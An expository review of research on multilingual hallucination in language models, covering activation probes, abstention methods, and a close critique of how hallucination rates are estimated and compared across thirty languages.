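### Signs of doubt inside the model

A developer can also look for doubt in the model's internal activations. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict whether an answer was right. It computes

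p = σ(v·h + b)

where h is a weighted average of the vectors from all the model's layers, v and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. They trained it only on questions and answers in French, then used it in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The questions were open-ended, so this test is closer to conversation than multiple choice. GPT-4.1 judged which answers were right and agreed with native speakers on 90.3% of a sample.

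For Qwen3 8B, the French-trained probe scored a right answer above a wrong one 82% of the time in French and Spanish, 73% in Polish and 70% in English (chance is 50%). A probe trained on English reached 78% in English, so much of the signal carried over from French. Most of it came from the middle layers, where languages seem to share representations. Calibration carried over less well, with an expected calibration error of 0.12 in French and 0.20 to 0.24 in the other three languages. The French-trained probe is therefore more useful for ranking answers by reliability than for estimating the probability that an answer is right.

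*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar signal before the model has written anything. The study used questions in eight languages, some with true premises and some with false ones, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" A probe trained on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B told the two kinds apart 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer, at the layer where probes transferred best.

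The model used this signal much less when it answered. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 30.6% on the false-premise questions in English, 8.2% in Khmer and 0.7% in Lao. A hint that the premise might be false raised its score from 19.7% to 44.2% in Vietnamese, but only to 2.0% in Lao. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 31.3% in Lao without the hint.

Xiao and colleagues narrowed the gap between languages without retraining the model. They fitted a linear function that maps activations in one language, such as Khmer, onto those in another, such as English, so that a probe trained on English would also work on Khmer. They also report that fine-tuning a model only to translate questions made it better at detecting questions outside its knowledge. Both results suggest that part of the problem lies in how well languages line up inside the model, so fixing it need not require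 training on uncertainty separately in each language.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train or prompt a model to abstain. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison across languages in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. They tested Aya-13B, a small model instruction-tuned in many languages, and two larger OpenAI models. They measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong.

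This score depends heavily on how much the model knows. If a model knows 30% of the answers, always answering scores 0.30 and always abstaining scores 0.70. A model that rarely abstains will therefore score lower in a language where it knows less, even if it is equally willing to abstain in every language.

In one method, the model states its confidence as a number. With this method, Aya-13B had an abstain accuracy of 0.613 on translated MMLU questions in eight high-resource languages and 0.486 in seven low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question. Less knowledge alone cannot explain this failure, because a constant number does not show which answers are wrong. With a method based on instruction tuning, abstain accuracy fell from 0.539 in the high-resource languages to 0.404 in the low-resource ones.

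Feng and colleagues did better by having the model review its own answer in three languages related to the language of the question, then decide whether the answer was true. Aya-13B scored 0.631 in high-resource languages and 0.635 in low-resource ones. Reviews in English alone gave 0.599 in the low-resource group, and reviews in the question's own language gave 0.551. The method requires several extra rounds of text generation for every question.

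No published experiment seems to have trained a model to say "I don't know" in one language and then measured how often it does so appropriately in others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a reason not to assume that this training would transfer, though it did not test transfer across languages. It trained a model to refuse 1,000 questions that the model had answered with hallucinations, and to keep its original answers to other questions. When the hallucinations had similar internal representations, a LLaMA model refused 82% of new cases of the same kind. Training on hallucinations with more varied representations generalised poorly.

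Transfer between languages adds a difficulty, because a model may recall a fact in English but not in Malay. English training data would teach it to answer questions about that fact, since its English answers are correct. If the model learns which topics are safe to answer, it will also answer those questions in Malay, even when it can't recall the fact. The same English examples could help it abstain in those cases if it instead learns to act on an internal signal of uncertainty that the two languages share.

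## Estimating hallucination rates in thirty languages

A chat assistant usually answers in several sentences, some of which may be wrong, and multiple-choice tests cannot measure how much of such an answer is hallucinated. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) estimated this for 11 open models in 30 languages, from German and Japanese to Basque, Urdu and Latin. They define a model's hallucination rate as the share of all tokens in its answers that are hallucinated.

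Paying people to check tens of thousands of answers in 30 languages would cost far too much, so the team trained a detector to do it. Because the detector makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, the team measured its accuracy in each language and corrected its hallucination counts accordingly. This correction is the most useful idea in the study, but it also causes much of the doubt about the results.

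### A detector trained on translated errors

The training data came from FAVA, an English dataset of about 30,000 passages in which GPT-4 had inserted six kinds of error. Suppose a passage describes a tram line with 12 stops. Changing 12 to 14 is an entity error, and writing that the city closed the line when it had extended it is a relation error. An inserted sentence can also contradict the source outright, describe a tram museum that does not exist, make a claim nobody can check, or call the line the prettiest in Europe. Claims of the last two kinds need not be false, so the hallucination rate covers more than factual errors.

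The team translated the passages into the 30 languages with NLLB, the translation system that Chirkova and Nikoulina also used, and transferred the error labels to the translated text. They then trained Llama 3 8B as the detector, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. The detector receives a Wikipedia text followed by an answer, and labels each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. Language models normally process each token using only the tokens before it. The team removed this restriction so that the detector could use the whole answer when judging each token.

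A single detector trained on all 30 languages worked better than a separate one for each language. In Turkish, for example, its F1 score against human labels was 72.5 out of 100, compared with 66.7 for the detector trained only on Turkish. F1 combines the two accuracy measures described below. When the detector also had to name the kind of error, its score in Turkish fell to 51.8. Ul Islam and colleagues therefore estimated only an overall rate, not separate rates for errors such as wrong names and invented events.

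### Correcting the count

The correction uses two measures of the detector's accuracy. Precision, P, is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated. Recall, R, is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. The estimated rate is

rate = (P × flagged tokens) / (R × all tokens)

Suppose a model's answers in one language contain 20,000 tokens and the detector flags 1,200 of them. If the detector's precision P is 0.8, about 960 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. If its recall R is 0.6, those 960 are 60% of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is about 1,600 and the hallucination rate is 8%, compared with 6% from the uncorrected count.

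The estimated rate is sensitive to errors in P and R. If the detector catches only 40% of the hallucinated tokens, the 960 imply a total of 2,400, and the estimate becomes 12% for the same answers.

P and R come from test passages with planted errors, and the formula assumes that they are the same on real answers. This is doubtful for precision, which depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 tokens of test text, 400 of them hallucinated, it flags 320 correctly and 30 wrongly, so its precision is 91%. In 1,000 tokens of real answers, 80 of them hallucinated, it flags 64 correctly and 46 wrongly. Its precision falls to 58%, although it still catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Using the 91% figure for these answers would give an estimated hallucination rate of 12.6%,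 when the true rate is 8%.

A different correction avoids this problem. If f is the share of sound tokens that the detector wrongly flags, then

rate = (flagged share − f) / (R − f)

In the example, this gives (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 8%, whatever the share of errors in the test text. The estimate is still valid only if R and f are the same for planted and real errors.

The study's test passages probably contain more errors than real answers do. Each passage started as an answer of three to five sentences, and human readers marked 5,777 errors in roughly 1,500 passages, or nearly four per passage. The published rates may therefore be too high. Comparisons between models in the same language are safer, because the formula multiplies every model's flagged share by the same P/R.

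### Planted errors and human labels

To make the test passages, the team gave 300 questions in each language to GPT-4. Half came from FAVA and half from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. GPT-4 answered each question from a reference text and then added errors of the six kinds, marking each one. This cost about $77 per language.

For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, the team also paid five people per language to find the errors in the same GPT-4 passages without seeing GPT-4's marks. Their labels can be used to check how well GPT-4's marks match a reader's judgement, but not whether the planted errors resemble the ones that small models make on their own.

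The readers also rated how likely the errors they had marked were to fool someone. They chose "likely" or "very likely" for 40.5% of the errors and "unlikely" or "very unlikely" for 46.5%. A model's own errors may well be more convincing than these, since they come from the same process as its correct statements. If they are also harder to detect, the detector's true recall is lower than the measured figure and the published rates are too low. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one from precision, but the two do not necessarily cancel out in a given language.

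The table gives the detector's precision and recall in percent, first against GPT-4's marks and then against the human labels. The formula multiplies the share of flagged tokens by P/R.

| Language | P and R, GPT-4's marks | P and R, human labels | P/R, GPT-4's marks | P/R, human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 93.3 / 74.8 | 74.0 / 53.4 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 80.3 / 66.3 | 70.7 / 53.9 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
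| German | 91.6 / 87.8 | 58.2 / 74.1 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 93.1 / 86.0 | 63.2 / 68.5 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 89.6 / 83.9 | 79.7 / 67.0 | 1.07 | 1.19 |

The detector performs much worse when measured against the human labels, unsurprisingly, since it learned from errors that GPT-4 had inserted and marked. Ul Islam and colleagues point out that precision and recall affect the estimate only through their ratio, so a detector can lose accuracy without distorting the rate if both fall by the same proportion. They fall by nearly the same proportion in Chinese, but in German precision falls much further than recall, and the estimated rate drops by a quarter.

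Using GPT-4's marks instead of human labels can greatly affect comparisons between languages. If the detector flags 10% of tokens in both German and Turkish, the estimated hallucination rates based on GPT-4's marks are almost equal, at 10.4% for German and 10.7% for Turkish. With the human labels, they are 7.9% and 11.9%.

To defend the use of planted errors, the team reports that rates corrected with GPT-4's marks correlate strongly with rates corrected with human labels (r = 0.83) for Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya 8B in the five languages. But both sets of rates are calculated from the same flagged tokens. Within one language they differ only by a constant factor, so they would correlate almost perfectly across the three models whatever the human labels were.

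Comparing the P/R columns of the table is a stricter test. The values from human labels and those from GPT-4's labels correlate at about 0.85, which is encouraging, although five languages are very few. The values from human labels also vary nearly three times as much, so GPT-4's labels may indicate which languages need a larger correction but understate how much the corrections differ.

Two choices in the labelling made agreement with GPT-4 more likely. First, candidates had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4's marks on ten sample passages before they could join. This screening had a practical purpose, because many people found the task too demanding and gave up. Second, all five readers in each language labelled a shared set of 50 passages, for which the team kept the labels of the reader who agreed most with GPT-4. The labels are therefore not a fully independent check, and they cover only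 languages with plenty of text.

### Questions from thirty Wikipedias

For the main measurement, the team picked articles at random from the Wikipedia in each language, leaving out short articles, those with little editing history and those tagged as unreferenced or unfinished. GPT-4 wrote at most two questions about each article. The final set has 51,133 questions on 25,685 articles. Most languages have between 1,500 and 2,000 questions, but Hindi has only 367. In a manual check of questions in five languages, the reference text contained the answer 98% of the time.

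Eleven instruction-tuned models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Aya 23, EuroLLM, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, answered the questions. The team divided the questions into five sets, used a different random seed for each, and ran three separately trained versions of the detector on the answers. This gave 15 estimates for each model in each language.

The reference text was only the article's opening summary, the part before the first heading. A model may add a true detail that the summary leaves out, and the detector might flag it as unverifiable or invented. The estimated hallucination rate could therefore be too high for models that produce more correct information than the summary contains.

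Shorter or vaguer answers can lower the hallucination rate. An "I don't know" reply adds tokens to the total but no hallucinations, and so does harmless padding. Ten hallucinated tokens are 10% of a 100-token answer, but 5% if the model adds 100 tokens of harmless generalities. Ul Islam and colleagues deliberately measured only whether the content was correct, not how much of the question it covered. When they read 60 answers from Aya 23 8B in German and Arabic, 10% contained repeated words or sentences and 5% were "I don't know" replies.

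### Sindhi lowest, Hebrew highest

The average hallucination rate across all languages was between 7% and 12%, depending on the model. Sindhi had the lowest rate at 5.83% and Hebrew the highest at 16.81%. This is surprising because the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and one would expect the models to be far better at Hebrew.

Ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and its share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, or the size of its Wikipedia. In the peer-reviewed version, presented in November 2025, they wrote more cautiously that rates seem uncorrelated with a language's digital footprint. Other studies, including *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, do find higher rates in languages with less text.

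Much of the gap between Hebrew and Sindhi comes from the correction. The detector caught only 33% of the planted errors in Hebrew, compared with 69% in Sindhi, while precision was about the same (83% and 82%). The formula therefore multiplies the share of flagged tokens by 2.5 in Hebrew and by 1.2 in Sindhi. Dividing the published rates by these factors gives flagged shares of about 6.7% in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi. If the detector catches 69% of the models' own errors in Hebrew, the Hebrew rate is about 8%, less than half the published figure. The 33% may be correct, but there are no human labels for Hebrew to check it against.

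The choice of languages also made a gap harder to find. Ul Islam and colleagues wanted to cover more language families, but GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote too poorly in languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil for the team to produce usable test passages. Small models are likely to do worst in these kinds of language, as Zheng and colleagues' English-only models did in Tamil.

The questions also differed between languages, because they came from different articles. If the longer articles in Sindhi mostly cover famous people and countries, while those in German include minor composers and small villages, the Sindhi questions are easier. That could hide a difference in how reliably the models answer in the two languages. Asking the same questions in every language would remove the problem, but the questions might then suit some cultures better than others.

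A low rate could also mean that the detector misses bad text. It was trained on passages with specific errors in otherwise sensible text. When a small model writes near-nonsense, as Llama 2 did in Greek and Icelandic, the text may contain no identifiable claim to flag. The team did not read a sample of the Sindhi answers, so this explanation is only a possibility.

Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, but answer length had almost no correlation with the hallucination rate across languages (r = −0.05). Suppose 8% of tokens are hallucinated in each of two languages, and answers average 400 tokens in the better-supported one and 150 in the other. An answer then contains, on average, 32 hallucinated tokens in the first language and 12 in the second. A user of the first language therefore reads more false or unsupported material per answer, but also more correct material.

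### Small and large models

The results for model size are easier to trust because the questions and corrections were the same for every model. Ul Islam and colleagues found that models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated more than models of 7 to 9 billion (p = 0.01). The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the highest average rate. The researchers note that earlier work on long English answers also found larger models more truthful, and Ryu and colleagues saw a similar trend in the faithfulness of summaries by Qwen3.5 models.

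The smaller Llama and Qwen models hallucinated significantly more than the larger ones, but the two EuroLLM models did not differ significantly. In the Gemma 2 family, the larger model had the significantly higher rate, although both rates were low. This may be because the larger Gemma adds more correct details that are missing from the reference summary, but nobody has checked this.

The p-value also calls for some caution. The 15 estimates for each model came from three versions of one detector applied to five sets of that model's answers. Repeating a measurement shows that a difference between two particular models is more than noise, but it is much weaker evidence about small models in general, for which the relevant sample size is 11 models from six families.

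Models of different sizes also differ in other ways. A larger model in the same family may have been pretrained on more text. In Gemma 2, for example, the 9-billion-parameter model was trained on 8 trillion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion. A developer choosing between two released models can still use the comparison, since they are choosing between whole models, with all these differences included.

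### Gemma 2 and the number of supported languages

Ul Islam and colleagues also compared each model's average hallucination rate with the number of languages its developer officially supports. Models with more supported languages tended to hallucinate more (r = 0.88, p = 0.049). The number of languages ranged from one for Gemma 2, which they count as supporting only English, to 35 for EuroLLM.

A correlation of 0.88 has a p-value of 0.049 if it is calculated from five data points. With six points the p-value would be about 0.02, and with 11 it would be about 0.0004. The comparison therefore seems to use only five points, one per family, and to leave out one of the six families. With five points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.99. Without Gemma 2 there would be only four points, and even a correlation of 0.94 would not be statistically significant.

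A plausible explanation for the correlation is that a small model has limited capacity, and spreading it over 35 languages could leave less room for facts. But the families also differ in their pretraining data, tuning methods and typical answer length, and five points are too few to separate these factors from language coverage.

Gemma 2 matters more here than the correlation does, because it is close to being a small model that learns dialogue in one language. Google's *Model Page* (2024) lists its output as English-language text. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the models on English-only prompts and replies, then trained them further with a reward model (a separate network that scores replies) that had also learned from English-only preference data. Yet the Gemma 2 models had the lowest average hallucination rates of all in 30 languages that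 do not include English.

This is evidence against the idea that English-only dialogue tuning necessarily causes a high hallucination rate in other languages. It does not show that such tuning is harmless, because Gemma 2 had several other advantages.

One was its training method. The 2B and 9B models learned by distillation, in which a small model is trained to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible next token, instead of learning only which token came next. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. Those benchmarks did not measure hallucination in other languages, but a model that learns more from the same text may also have more facts to draw on.

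Gemma 2 was also less of an English-only model than its label suggests. Its pretraining data was "primarily" English, but with 8 trillion tokens, even a 1% share of other languages would be 80 billion tokens. It also inherited a 256,000-token vocabulary that Google had designed for many languages. The number of languages a developer declares reflects how many it is prepared to support, and the model may have learned many more.

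The third advantage came from the tuning. The Gemma team added examples that encouraged hedging, refusals and closer use of the supplied context, and found that these examples improved factuality scores without lowering other scores. They also chose the final data mixture partly to reduce hallucinations. If the model learned to hedge from English examples and then also hedged in Turkish and Korean, English-only tuning may have lowered its hallucination rate in those languages. *Gemma 2* does not test this, but the contrast with the calibration experiments is suggestive, since Huang and colleagues made the base version of Gemma 2 2B badly overconfident by tuning it on public datasets.

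Gemma's answers may also have contained fewer claims, or some may have been in English. The team manually read only Aya 23's answers, so it cannot rule out either explanation.

To isolate the effect of the tuning language, researchers would have to compare copies of the Gemma 2 base model tuned in different languages with one another and with the untuned original. They would also have to include English among the test languages. Ul Islam and colleagues did not test English, so their results cannot show how much more Gemma 2 hallucinates in Turkish, for example, than in English, the language of its dialogue training.

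## Why other measurements rank languages differently

Ul Islam and colleagues found no link between a language's hallucination rate and the amount of text available in it, but other studies have found one. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as an error, which text it checks answers against, and who or what does the checking.

Chataigner and colleagues counted claims in biographies and found lower accuracy in languages such as Tamil and Swahili than in English. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* counted tokens in answers about a supplied text and found the highest rates in Icelandic. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, compared chatbot replies with human ones and concluded that models hallucinate very little in Mandarin but much more in Hindi and Farsi.

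| Study | Unit | Reference | Judge | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Claim | Wikipedia, in English or the answer's language | Mistral 7B | Six, 7 to 72 billion parameters |
| *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* | Token, or whole answer | Wikipedia text given to the model | A trained classifier for each language | Five, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Das and colleagues | Overlap with one reply | The next line of a translated dialogue | Mainly a word-matching formula | Six, with inconsistently reported sizes |

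All three studies tested released models, so none isolates the effect of dialogue tuning in one language. But anyone who runs that experiment has to make the same measurement choices.

### Claims, tokens and whole answers

Suppose an English answer contains 20 claims, 2 of them false, and an Icelandic answer to the same question contains 4 claims, 1 of them false. The English answer has twice as many errors but a lower hallucination rate, 10% of claims compared with 25%. A study that counts answers with at least one error would count both and find no difference between the languages.

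Chataigner and colleagues used FActScore, a metric that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced for English in 2023. A language model splits an answer into short claims that each carry one piece of information, such as a birthplace. It then reads each claim next to a passage from a reference text and decides whether the passage supports it. The score is

score = p × (supported claims / all claims)

where p is a penalty for short answers. Without the penalty, a model could score 100% by stating one safe fact. Answers with more than ten claims lose nothing, but an answer with five claims, all of them correct, scores well below 50%.

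The six models were Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2 in two sizes each, all since superseded. Each model wrote biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages from three differently worded prompts. Mistral 7B did the splitting and checking. Its scores differed from human scores by 9 to 11 points on English biographies that people had already checked.

Chataigner and colleagues ran the test in three ways. In the first, an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, such as Tamil. GPT-4 then translated the answer into English, and it was checked against English Wikipedia. In the second, the prompt was also in Tamil. The third used the same answers as the second but checked them against Tamil Wikipedia without translating them. Each cell below gives the average score (%) and then the average number of claims.

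| Languages | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, local Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 73.7 / 79 | 71.8 / 82 | 70.3 / 103 |
| High-resource | 70.2 / 68 | 69.3 / 73 | 58.5 / 65 |
| Medium-resource | 64.7 / 54 | 61.3 / 59 | 47.8 / 49 |
| Low-resource | 56.9 / 38 | 47.6 / 34 | 44.4 / 53 |

In all three tests, languages with less text score lower, but they do not have more errors. In the first test, roughly 21 of the 79 claims in an English biography lack support (about 26%), compared with roughly 16 of 38 (43%) in a low-resource language. These counts are approximate because they are products of averages, but they show the same reversal in real data as in the invented example.

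The length penalty may also widen the gap. Biographies with ten claims or fewer lose marks even when every claim is true, and more of the biographies in low-resource languages may be that short.

The number of claims also depends on how the judge splits the text. The second and third tests scored the same answers, yet Mistral extracted 34 claims per low-resource biography in one and 53 in the other. Even in English, where the two tests should be almost identical, the number rose from 82 to 103.

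### What the reference leaves out

When Chataigner and colleagues checked answers against local-language Wikipedia instead of English Wikipedia, scores in high-resource languages fell by almost 11 points. The answers were the same, so the models cannot have caused the fall. Local articles may lack facts in the English ones, and Mistral may judge less accurately in languages other than English. The fall was most noticeable in Chinese and Japanese, which have large Wikipedias, so missing facts may not be the main cause there.

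Using English Wikipedia as the reference for every language also biases the scores. Chataigner and colleagues translated other Wikipedias' summaries about the same people into English and scored them as if a model had written them. These translations scored much lower than the English summaries, which typically scored 90% to 100% against themselves. A Korean article can include a true detail that the English one omits, and a model that repeats this detail will seem to hallucinate. Many of the 485 people are American and English Wikipedia covers them well, which reduces this problem somewhat.

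The comparison between the first two tests is more informative about the models because both tests use the same reference. In low-resource languages, scores were 9 points higher when the prompt was in English, even though the answer still had to be in the low-resource language. This fits the evidence that small models can often retrieve a fact in English but not in another language.

Both tests depend on translation into English. *Multi-FAct* (2024), which also translates answers before checking them, tested this step by translating human-scored English biographies into other languages and running the full procedure on them. The resulting scores were not much less accurate. This is reassuring for clear text, but a small model's confused Tamil is harder to translate, and a translator might correct a false sentence or make a meaningless one seem sensible.

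Wrong-language answers can distort the results before any fact-checking starts. Only 22% of the Llama 3 models' answers to non-English prompts passed the initial checks, because the models tended to reply in English. Adding a phrase such as "in French" to the translated prompt raised the share to 88%. Even then, the models rarely wrote in Malay or Javanese, so the scores for those languages are based on the few answers that passed.

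### Tokens and answers in Icelandic

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* avoids gaps in Wikipedia by giving the model, with each question, a Wikipedia article that contains the answer word for word. The test therefore measures faithfulness to the article rather than stored knowledge.

To train the classifiers, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers with false facts, dates or numbers and mark the altered parts. They made this data for 215 languages and trained classifiers for 30 European ones. Each classifier learned from 4,000 questions, each with a true and a false answer. The published model results cover four languages. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tokens the classifier flagged, and the second is the percentage of answers with at least one flagged token.

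| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 / 7 | 9 / 17 | 17 / 52 | 36 / 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 8 / 13 | 20 / 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 8 / 12 | 17 / 26 |
| Cogito-Qwen 32B | 1 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 9 | 18 / 18 |
| Cogito-Llama 70B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 8 | 15 / 19 |

Every model has its highest hallucination rate in Icelandic, whichever unit is used, but the size of the gap depends on the unit. For Qwen3-0.6B, the Icelandic rate is about twice the Danish rate by tokens but only 15% higher by answers. The unit also affects how the models rank in Icelandic, where Cogito-Llama 70B has the lowest rate by tokens and Cogito-Qwen 32B has the lowest by answers.

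Qwen3-0.6B is far worse than the others, especially outside English. Among the four larger models, size is not a good guide to performance. Their scores mostly differ by a few points, and Qwen3-14B does better in German than models two and five times as large. The comparison includes no model between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters, so it is little help to a developer choosing between models of 1 and 4 billion.

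The Icelandic rates may be too high. Unlike Ul Islam and colleagues' counts, they are not corrected for the detector's precision and recall. The researchers published the classifier's accuracy on false answers only for Danish and German, with F1 scores of 86.9 and 86.3 out of 100 on unsupported tokens. They warn that it may flag supported tokens too often in lower-resource languages. If it wrongly flagged 10% of supported Icelandic tokens, false alarms would account for about 9 of the 15 to 20 percentage points measured for the larger models.

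The researchers also warn that text in lower-resource languages usually splits into more tokens, which could inflate the rates. The share of tokens that are hallucinated changes if some words split into more tokens than others, but not if every word splits into twice as many. Suppose an answer has ten words, including one wrong word, a name. If each word is one token, the rate is 10%. If the name splits into six tokens and each of the other words into two, the rate is 6 out of 24, or 25%.

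Extra tokens can raise the answer-level rate because each one is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, independently of one another, a false alarm will appear in about 10% of correct 10-token answers and about 26% of correct 30-token answers.

### When word overlap stands in for truth

Das and colleagues used two English collections of everyday dialogue, BlendedSkillTalk and DailyDialog. GPT-3.5 translated the conversations into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, and people checked the translations. The researchers gave each model one speaker's line and compared its reply with the other speaker's actual reply.

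Their main measure was ROUGE. Its ROUGE-L version finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing other words in between. If that sequence has length s, then

P = s / words in the reply, R = s / words in the reference, ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the false reply "Sydney is the capital of Australia" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83. The true reply "It's Canberra" scores 0.25.

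Many researchers treat an answer to a factual question as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3, a rule that would accept Sydney and reject Canberra. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this rule on 200 English answers from Mistral 7B. Human judges found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L marked as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% of those marked by GPT-4o-mini. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample. The larger problem is that repeating words can change an answer's ROUGE-L score without changing the facts.

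Casual conversation is even harder to score, since there is often no correct reply. In one of the conversations, a speaker asks how old the other's children are, and the reference reply begins "5 & 7". GPT-3.5 replied in Hindi that it would be happy to help answer the question, which is irrelevant but not a factual error. A truthful reply that the model has no children would also share almost no words with the reference. When GPT-4o replied that it is an AI and has no personal taste in clothes, Das and colleagues even listed the reply as a hallucination.

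*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) documented this weakness by comparing word-overlap scores with human ratings of dialogue replies. The two correlated weakly on Twitter conversations and not at all on technical support conversations. In one example, a reasonable reply to a suggestion to see a movie would have scored zero on BLEU, another word-overlap measure.

On the BlendedSkillTalk test set, ROUGE-L scores (apparently out of 100) ranged from 1.8 to 2.9 in Hindi, from 3.2 to 3.8 in Farsi and from 0.02 to 1.1 in Mandarin. Das and colleagues interpret the low Mandarin scores as a sign of few hallucinations, but when they compare models in Hindi, they interpret lower scores as a sign of more hallucinations. These interpretations cannot both be right, so the ranking of the three languages depends on which one a reader accepts.

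The Mandarin scores may also be an artefact of how the software splits text. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text only at spaces would treat a whole clause as one word and find a match only if both replies contained exactly the same clause. Das and colleagues do not explain how they split the text, but splitting at spaces would account for GPT-4o's score of 0.02.

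The researchers also used FactCC, a classifier for factual consistency, and an entailment model. Both gave scores above 80% in Mandarin, while the entailment score fell as low as 5.5% for GPT-4o in Farsi. These scores are consistent with the researchers' conclusion. Native speakers reported mostly partial hallucinations in Mandarin and a mixture of partial and complete ones in the other two languages. Their reading is the best evidence in the study, but it would be much stronger with a count of false statements, a measure of agreement between readers, and a separate category for irrelevant replies.

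The study cannot show how model size matters, because its descriptions of the models conflict. The results section lists a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.8 billion, while the appendix gives 14 billion and 7 billion. The appendix also describes using Gemini 2.0, while the results tables list Gemma 2.0.

### Several rankings from the same texts

The choice of metric can change the ranking even when the texts stay the same. In *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024) had BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual version of BLOOMZ, write biographies of 500 people in 19 languages. They discarded texts in the wrong language and compared the rest with Wikipedia.

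The table shows four of the languages. ROUGE-1 precision is the percentage of words in the biography that also appear in the Wikipedia article. The next two measures come from an entailment model. One subtracts the strongest sign of contradiction from the strongest sign of support, so higher is better. The other estimates how much of the text the article neither supports nor contradicts, so lower is better.

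| Language | Average tokens | In the right language (%) | ROUGE-1 precision (%) | Support minus contradiction | Unverifiable content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 78.3 | 96.0 | 87.6 | −0.60 | 0.19 |
| German | 63.3 | 2.8 | 71.3 | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| Swedish | 7.6 | 1.8 | 86.4 | −0.40 | 0.63 |
| Hungarian | 0.8 | 14.4 | 64.7 | −0.53 | 0.97 |

The model hardly functions in Swedish. Its outputs there average fewer than eight tokens, and almost all outputs with an identifiable language are in the wrong one. Yet Swedish nearly matches English on word overlap and scores better on support minus contradiction, though it does far worse on unverifiable content. A table with only one of the last three columns would hide how poorly the model works in Swedish.

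Kang and colleagues had native speakers check some of the English and Chinese texts. Word-overlap scores did not match the speakers' judgements. The entailment model was useful for whole sentences but poor at finding single false facts, and Kang and colleagues conclude that such models fail in lower-resource languages. A study that relies on these models could therefore miss hallucinations in the languages where users most need a warning.

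### Do detectors weaken too?

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compares how much models and their detectors deteriorate outside English. The study tested two Mistral and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some had short factual answers, such as the capital of a county. Others were multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, which does not cover Urdu.

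The most successful detectors were small classifiers that use a model's internal activations or attention scores as input. Datta and colleagues also tried two methods that sample several answers and check whether they disagree. They measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50%.

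On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 77% in English and about two-thirds lower in Bengali and Urdu. The activation-based detector's AUROC was 79% in English and fell by only 6% in Bengali and 11% in Urdu. Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are often much more stable than the models they monitor. They suggest that separating right answers from wrong ones is easier than choosing the right words from a large vocabulary.

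The comparison of percentage drops makes the detectors look somewhat too good, because accuracy can fall to zero but a useless detector still has an AUROC of 50%. An 11% drop from an AUROC of 79% leaves about 70%, so the detector has lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. This loss is still much smaller than the fall in the models' accuracy.

The contrast disappears on multiple-choice science questions after adjusting for guessing. In Bengali, average accuracy fell by 31% and AUROC by 18%, but guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right. Both the models and the detectors lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

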